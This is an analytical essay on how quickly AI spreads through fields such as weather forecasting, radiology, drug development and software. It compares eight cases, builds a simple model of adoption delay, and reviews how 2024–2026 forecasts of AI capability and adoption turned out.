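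Critics also doubt that better research tools lead to more drugs. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster, and by their estimate a chemist could make about 800 times as many molecules in a year. Amodei could reply that those tools sped up individual steps, whereas the AI he has in mind would also choose the targets and design the trials. If it chose targets well, far fewer drugs would fail in phase 2, and the gain could approach the elevenfold limit in the table. The 2024 analysis of phase 2 results found no sign of this yet, but it covers molecules from much weaker AI than he describes.

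The other way to shorten trials is to measure something that changes before the patient's health does. In July 2026 the FDA approved enlicitide for lowering LDL cholesterol, so its maker did not have to wait for proof that it prevented heart attacks. AI might find similar early signs for diseases that have none, but researchers would still have to check that those signs predict what happens to patients. In 2006 Pfizer abandoned torcetrapib, which had greatly improved patients' cholesterol readings, after a trial in 15,000 people showed more deaths among those taking it than among those who were not.

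## Why fields differ, and how to forecast the delay

Insilico Medicine took rentosertib from a target to a drug candidate in about 18 months, but testing and approving the drug will probably take nine more years. ECMWF put an AI weather model into daily operation three years after the FourCastNet paper. In both cases AI could do its part early, and most of the delay came from the steps people had to complete afterwards. Forecasters can roughly estimate how long a field will take to benefit from AI by estimating how long each of those steps will take.

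### Eight cases compared

Each delay in the table is the time from the first usable version to routine use in the field. Both dates are debatable, as they were for radio and the Internet.

| Case | Time from working capability to routine use | Cost of checking a result | Outside permission | New physical steps | Reorganisation | Gains after the first jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory electrification | about 36 years | low | little | wiring, new buildings | heavy | larger than the first |
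| Consumer Internet | 5 years to 50 million Americans, a decade or two for shopping | low | little | home computers, warehouses | heavy for shops | yes, after a crash |
| Generative AI in offices | not yet routine: 6.3% of working hours after 3.5 years | high, because someone has to read the output | seldom | none | heavy, mostly still to come | no rise in time saved per hour of use |
| Software | about a year at Anthropic, longer elsewhere | very low where tests exist | none | none | moderate | yes |
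| Mathematics | 6 to 16 months | low with a formal proof | none | none | little so far | yes |
| Weather forecasting | about 3 years | very low, within days | none | none | little | smaller so far |
| Radiology | over 6 years, and still partial | high | regulator, months | scans, biopsies | moderate | small |
| Drug development | about 9 years, expected | very high | regulator, about a year after the trials | trials in patients | little | too early to tell |

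In the three fastest cases (mathematics, software and weather forecasting), people can check results easily, need no outside approval and don't have to build anything physical. No one of these features explains the order of the fields by itself. A mill owner in 1900 could measure output easily and needed no regulator, but had to put up a new building to get the full gain from electricity. Office workers already have the equipment for generative AI, but someone has to read what it writes, and most firms have kept their old procedures.

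Plenty of good examples can apparently make up for the lack of an easy way to check results. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson notes that AI writes good essays, probably because language models learned from enormous collections of human writing. Weather forecasters had both plenty of examples and an easy way to check their results.

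An easy check on predictions can also mislead. Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Terence Tao, *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, gives the example of Copernicus's model of circular orbits around the Sun, which made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's Earth-centred model. A program that rewarded accuracy alone would have kept Ptolemy's model. Confirming a correct idea can take decades, so fields that depend on new ideas may move more slowly than the table suggests.

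Eight cases are weak evidence about why fields differ. If three of them count as fast, a feature that three cases have and five lack has a 1 in 56 chance of matching speed perfectly by luck. With five such features, the chance that at least one matches is about 9%. Whoever fills in the table already knows which fields were fast, and may be tempted to rate those fields' reorganisation as "little". The cases also come from different eras, and including law, customer service or self-driving cars might have changed the pattern. The table helps a forecaster decide which delays to look for, but estimating the length of each requires evidence from the field itself.

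### A simple model of the delay

The forecast adds up four periods:

delay = time until AI is reliable enough + approval + rollout + reorganisation

Rollout means building, buying and installing the tool, while reorganisation means changing who does what. Mint gives the example of an insurer handling a claim for a dented car. Most companies use AI to speed up the paperwork but keep every layer of review. The larger gain would come from a new process in which AI assesses the damage from the customer's photos, approves the claim and triggers the payment almost immediately.

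How reliable AI has to be depends on what mistakes cost and how easily people can catch them. Using AI for a task pays if

p × S > K + (1 − p) × (1 − c) × E

where p is the chance that the AI is right, S is what a right answer saves, K is the cost of checking, c is the share of mistakes the check catches, and E is the cost of a mistake that gets through. Suppose a right answer saves $50 and an undetected mistake costs $10,000. Without a check, the AI has to be right 99.5% of the time. With an automatic check that costs $5 and catches 99% of mistakes, 70% is enough. This is why mathematicians could profit from a system that solved only 2.5% of the problems it tried.

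METR's success curve gives a rough idea of how long a higher standard takes to reach. To succeed with probability p on tasks of length t, a model needs a time horizon of

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β at 0.7, a model needs a time horizon of 23 hours to reach 90% success on one-hour tasks, and the best public models have passed that. Reaching 99% requires a horizon of about 710 hours, and 99.9% requires about 19,300 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models will reach those levels in 17 and 34 months, so each extra nine adds about 17 months.

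These dates are probably too early for real work. The curve is least certain at its extremes, and the 33-fold gap that Naam found between test results and OpenAI's records would add 18 months, which would delay high-assurance work on one-hour tasks until about 2031. That is compatible with an article that Kapoor wrote with forecasters who expect much faster change. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) predicted that rare errors would keep AI unsuitable for such settings until at least 2029.

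### One fast field and one slow one

The next table applies the model to ECMWF's weather model and to breast screening with AI.

| Step | ECMWF's AI weather model | AI-supported breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes reliable enough | 10 months (FourCastNet to GraphCast) | none (good enough to test in April 2021) |
| Approval | 12 months of trial forecasts | 57 months (the MASAI trial) |
| Rollout | 14 months to build its own model | about 6 years |
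| Reorganisation | almost none | up to 5 years |
| Total | 3 years | 11 to 16 years |

The rollout figure for breast screening comes from older mammogram-marking software, which took about six years to reach three quarters of Medicare patients' screenings. Medicare paid extra for it, so six years may be optimistic. The five years for reorganisation is the time it takes to train a radiologist, because a health service that needs fewer mammogram readers can adjust only as doctors retire, retrain or choose other specialties. If the count starts in April 2021, AI-supported screening would become routine between 2032 and 2037.

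The steps can overlap. Hospitals can install software before a trial ends, and the makers of COVID-19 vaccines overlapped almost every step. The sum of the steps' durations is therefore closer to an upper limit, unless a step fails and people have to repeat it.

Faster progress in AI shortens only some of these steps. If AI had improved twice as fast, ECMWF might have had good enough models five months sooner. Breast screening would have saved no time, because the software was already good enough and the researchers were waiting for tumours to appear.

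*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) notes that few researchers have built quantitative models of how AI spreads. In the paper's own model, each technology follows an S-curve whose ceiling rises as related technologies develop. Growth can therefore flatten and then start again, much as it did for online shopping after broadband and smartphones arrived. When the model includes investment, too much of it produces booms and crashes. A crash in AI spending would lengthen rollouts even if AI models kept improving, and the simple sum leaves out that risk.

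### What changes during a three-year rollout

If the time horizon of the best public models doubled every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues estimated, it would double ten times during a three-year rollout. It would grow 1,024-fold, from 27 hours to about 27,600, or roughly 14 working years. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow only 35-fold.

For an adopter whose tasks take an hour, this would mainly mean fewer mistakes. By METR's curve, failures on such tasks would fall from one in 11 to one in 1,300. A job that AI does too badly at the start of the rollout may be easy for it by the end. A firm should therefore make the model easy to replace, spend little on workarounds for its current weaknesses, and keep a list of failed tasks to retry with each new version.

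The bottleneck formula still applies, so the firm's work as a whole would not become a thousand times faster.

The thousandfold rise is also a poor reason to wait. A firm that starts three years later gets a better model on its first day, but it still has to clean up its data, settle who is responsible for mistakes and train its staff. A competitor that started earlier has already done this work and gets the same model through its subscription. Waiting makes more sense for spending tied to one version of the software, such as a five-year trial of a program that its maker will soon replace.

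### The case for slow diffusion

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and transform society. They argue that the pace of this transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. In medicine, for example, they accept that clinical trials limit how much patients can benefit from faster drug discovery, and ask how to speed up trials, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations.

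*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the argument more fully. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the Internet, which they consider transformative. They expect diffusion to take decades where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers tried it on hospital patients. Hospitals that have seen such failures will test the next tool for longer, even if it is much better.

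The recent record supports them. Between 2024 and 2026 models learned to complete far longer tasks, but workers did not report saving more time for each hour they used AI. Kapoor and his co-authors also see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended tasks. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Much office work is also open-ended. James Landay, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told Mint he expected organisations to need five to ten years to transform.

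Hanson also says that programmers' total pay has not risen noticeably, though economists would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. This is weaker evidence, because total pay could fall if AI replaced some programmers and demand for software did not grow fast enough to make up for it.

### The case for fast diffusion

People who expect fast diffusion argue that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can do part of its own rollout, and more of it as it becomes more capable. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, document the old procedures and help train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the mill around it. Base rates from steamships and electricity, which depended on people to install them, would then be misleading. A very capable AI might need hardly any reorganisation, since companies already know how to take on a new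 remote worker.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, has modeled the feedback behind this view, in which AI does a growing share of AI research, which produces better AI, which then does even more of the research. Progress accelerates without extra computers if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, and slows down again if the gain is smaller than that. The Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, interviewed in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, describes an extreme version as perhaps ten years of progress in six months.

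AI companies provide the best evidence that adoption can accelerate. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

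Larger companies elsewhere may find it harder, but AI could help them too. In a 2026 post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, suggests that very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones. AI managers might divide a project into tasks for other AIs and keep far more detailed records than human teams do. She doubts this will work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and splitting up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

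This argument is strongest for office work, where most of the delay is work done at a desk, and weakest where people must wait for something physical to happen. An agent could perhaps have cut ECMWF's 14 months of building to a few weeks, but the Swedish trial would still have had to wait for interval cancers to appear. AI companies are also unusual adopters, because their employees build the tools. Patel himself, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), rejects the idea that current models could automate all white-collar work. He thinks their limited ability to learn on the job still makes them less productive.

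### What would separate the two positions

Both sides expect better models, so another impressive test result would not settle the disagreement. A new firm built around AI outperforming an old one would settle little, because people who expect slow adoption also expect it to be easier for new firms, which have no established way of working to change.

The most useful comparison would be between rollouts that start in different years. For example, researchers could measure how long insurers that began using AI for claims in 2024, 2026 and 2028 take to redesign the process. If the later groups take about as long as the earlier ones despite much better models, people and organisations are limiting the speed of adoption. If the later groups take much less time, AI is speeding up its own adoption.

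Published statistics will provide an earlier hint. The share of American working hours in which people use generative AI has been growing by about 28% a year. At that pace it would rise from 6.3% in mid-2026 to about 8% in mid-2027 and 10% in mid-2028. If it doubled every year instead, it would pass 12% by mid-2027 and 25% by mid-2028. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that a panel of experts expected 18% by 2030, almost exactly what the present trend would produce. But this measure will become less reliable as agents do more work unattended, because it counts only hours in which a person uses AI.

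Two economists can agree on a 20% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and still hold radically different views of how it would affect output and employment, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026).

### How forecasts of capability have fared

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The longest at the time was about five hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in February she wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative" and that she now expected more than 100 hours by December.

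Her first forecast has proved more accurate than she feared. In November METR estimated the best public models at up to 27 hours, near her January median and far below her revision. The figures are not strictly comparable, because METR was using harder tasks by then, and the companies have stronger unreleased models. The February estimate was also very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and forecasters can overreact to one noisy measurement as easily as they underreact to a trend.

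AI progress outpaced the forecasts of a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute more clearly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May, that asked what the longest horizon at 80% success would be by the end of 2026. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, forecast 3.5. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR measured a preview of Claude Mythos at three hours and six minutes, close to both medians.

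The panel's experts expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. Starting from 1.5 hours, the experts' date implies a doubling roughly every 20 months, about three times the doubling time in the slowest trend METR had published. For AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives this century.

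Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that too few long-range forecasts have reached their dates to show whose methods work. They cite a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to the time needed for deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The gap is better evidence of how much the answer depends on whether people are asked about tasks or whole occupations.

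Opinions have also changed direction quickly. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that expected dates for transformative AI moved closer in early 2025 and further away later that year. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, but in November he announced that he expected it by 2030. AI's performance in mathematics persuaded him. He argues that AI research suits current models even better, because a laboratory mainly needs to know whether a new method improves training and does not need a theory of why.

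Erdil puts the chance of such a self-accelerating process within three years at 10 to 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040, though he expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. None of these forecasts can be checked yet, and Patel's change of mind shows only that the evidence from mathematics persuaded one well-informed observer.

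### How forecasts of adoption have fared

Forecasts of adoption have more often been too fast than too slow. In 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By February 2026 he could say this had happened at Anthropic, but not in the industry as a whole, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* calls the prediction "clearly wrong". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had expected fully autonomous AIs to enter the workforce in 2025.

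| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | |
| Cotra, January 2026: 24-hour horizon by year's end | up to 27 hours in November, on harder tasks | small |
| Expert panel, spring 2026: 3.4 hours at 80% success by year's end | 3.1 hours by 8 May | too slow |
| Greenblatt: AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | about 2 times at Anthropic | too slow |
| Cotra, December 2024: test scores in 2025 | somewhat lower | too fast |
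| **Adoption** | | |
| US firms, 2023: 25% more firms using AI in six months | 14% | too fast |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months | only at some companies | too fast |
| US firms, late 2025: just over 20% using AI in six months | just over 21% | small |
| Cotra, December 2024: AI companies' revenue in 2025 | much higher | too slow |

The errors mostly ran in opposite directions, with capability arriving sooner than people expected and adoption later, but both halves of the table have exceptions. The sample is small, and people remember bold, failed forecasts more than dull, correct ones. Similarly, Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, but asks what happened to the growth and job losses that others predicted.

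Economists have built this difference into their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 of them between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 61% chance that AI would make moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days, and robots can do basic housework. If METR's trend continues, AI would complete such coding tasks with 50% success in early 2027, while the robots may come later.

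Yet *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a median forecast for American economic growth of 2.5% a year, against the 2% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect. Even if AI progress were rapid, the economists expected growth of only about 3.5%. Several pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and computers took to raise productivity. Their caution about adoption fits the record so far, but their forecast for the rapid scenario can't be tested until AI can do much more than it could when they answered.

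According to Planned Obsolescence, revenue was the adoption measure that Cotra greatly underestimated. Revenue can grow much faster than the number of users because existing customers can increase their spending many times over. It can also stall if they stop doing so. By November 2026, Hanson was writing that AI companies' revenue had levelled off far below what their spending would require.
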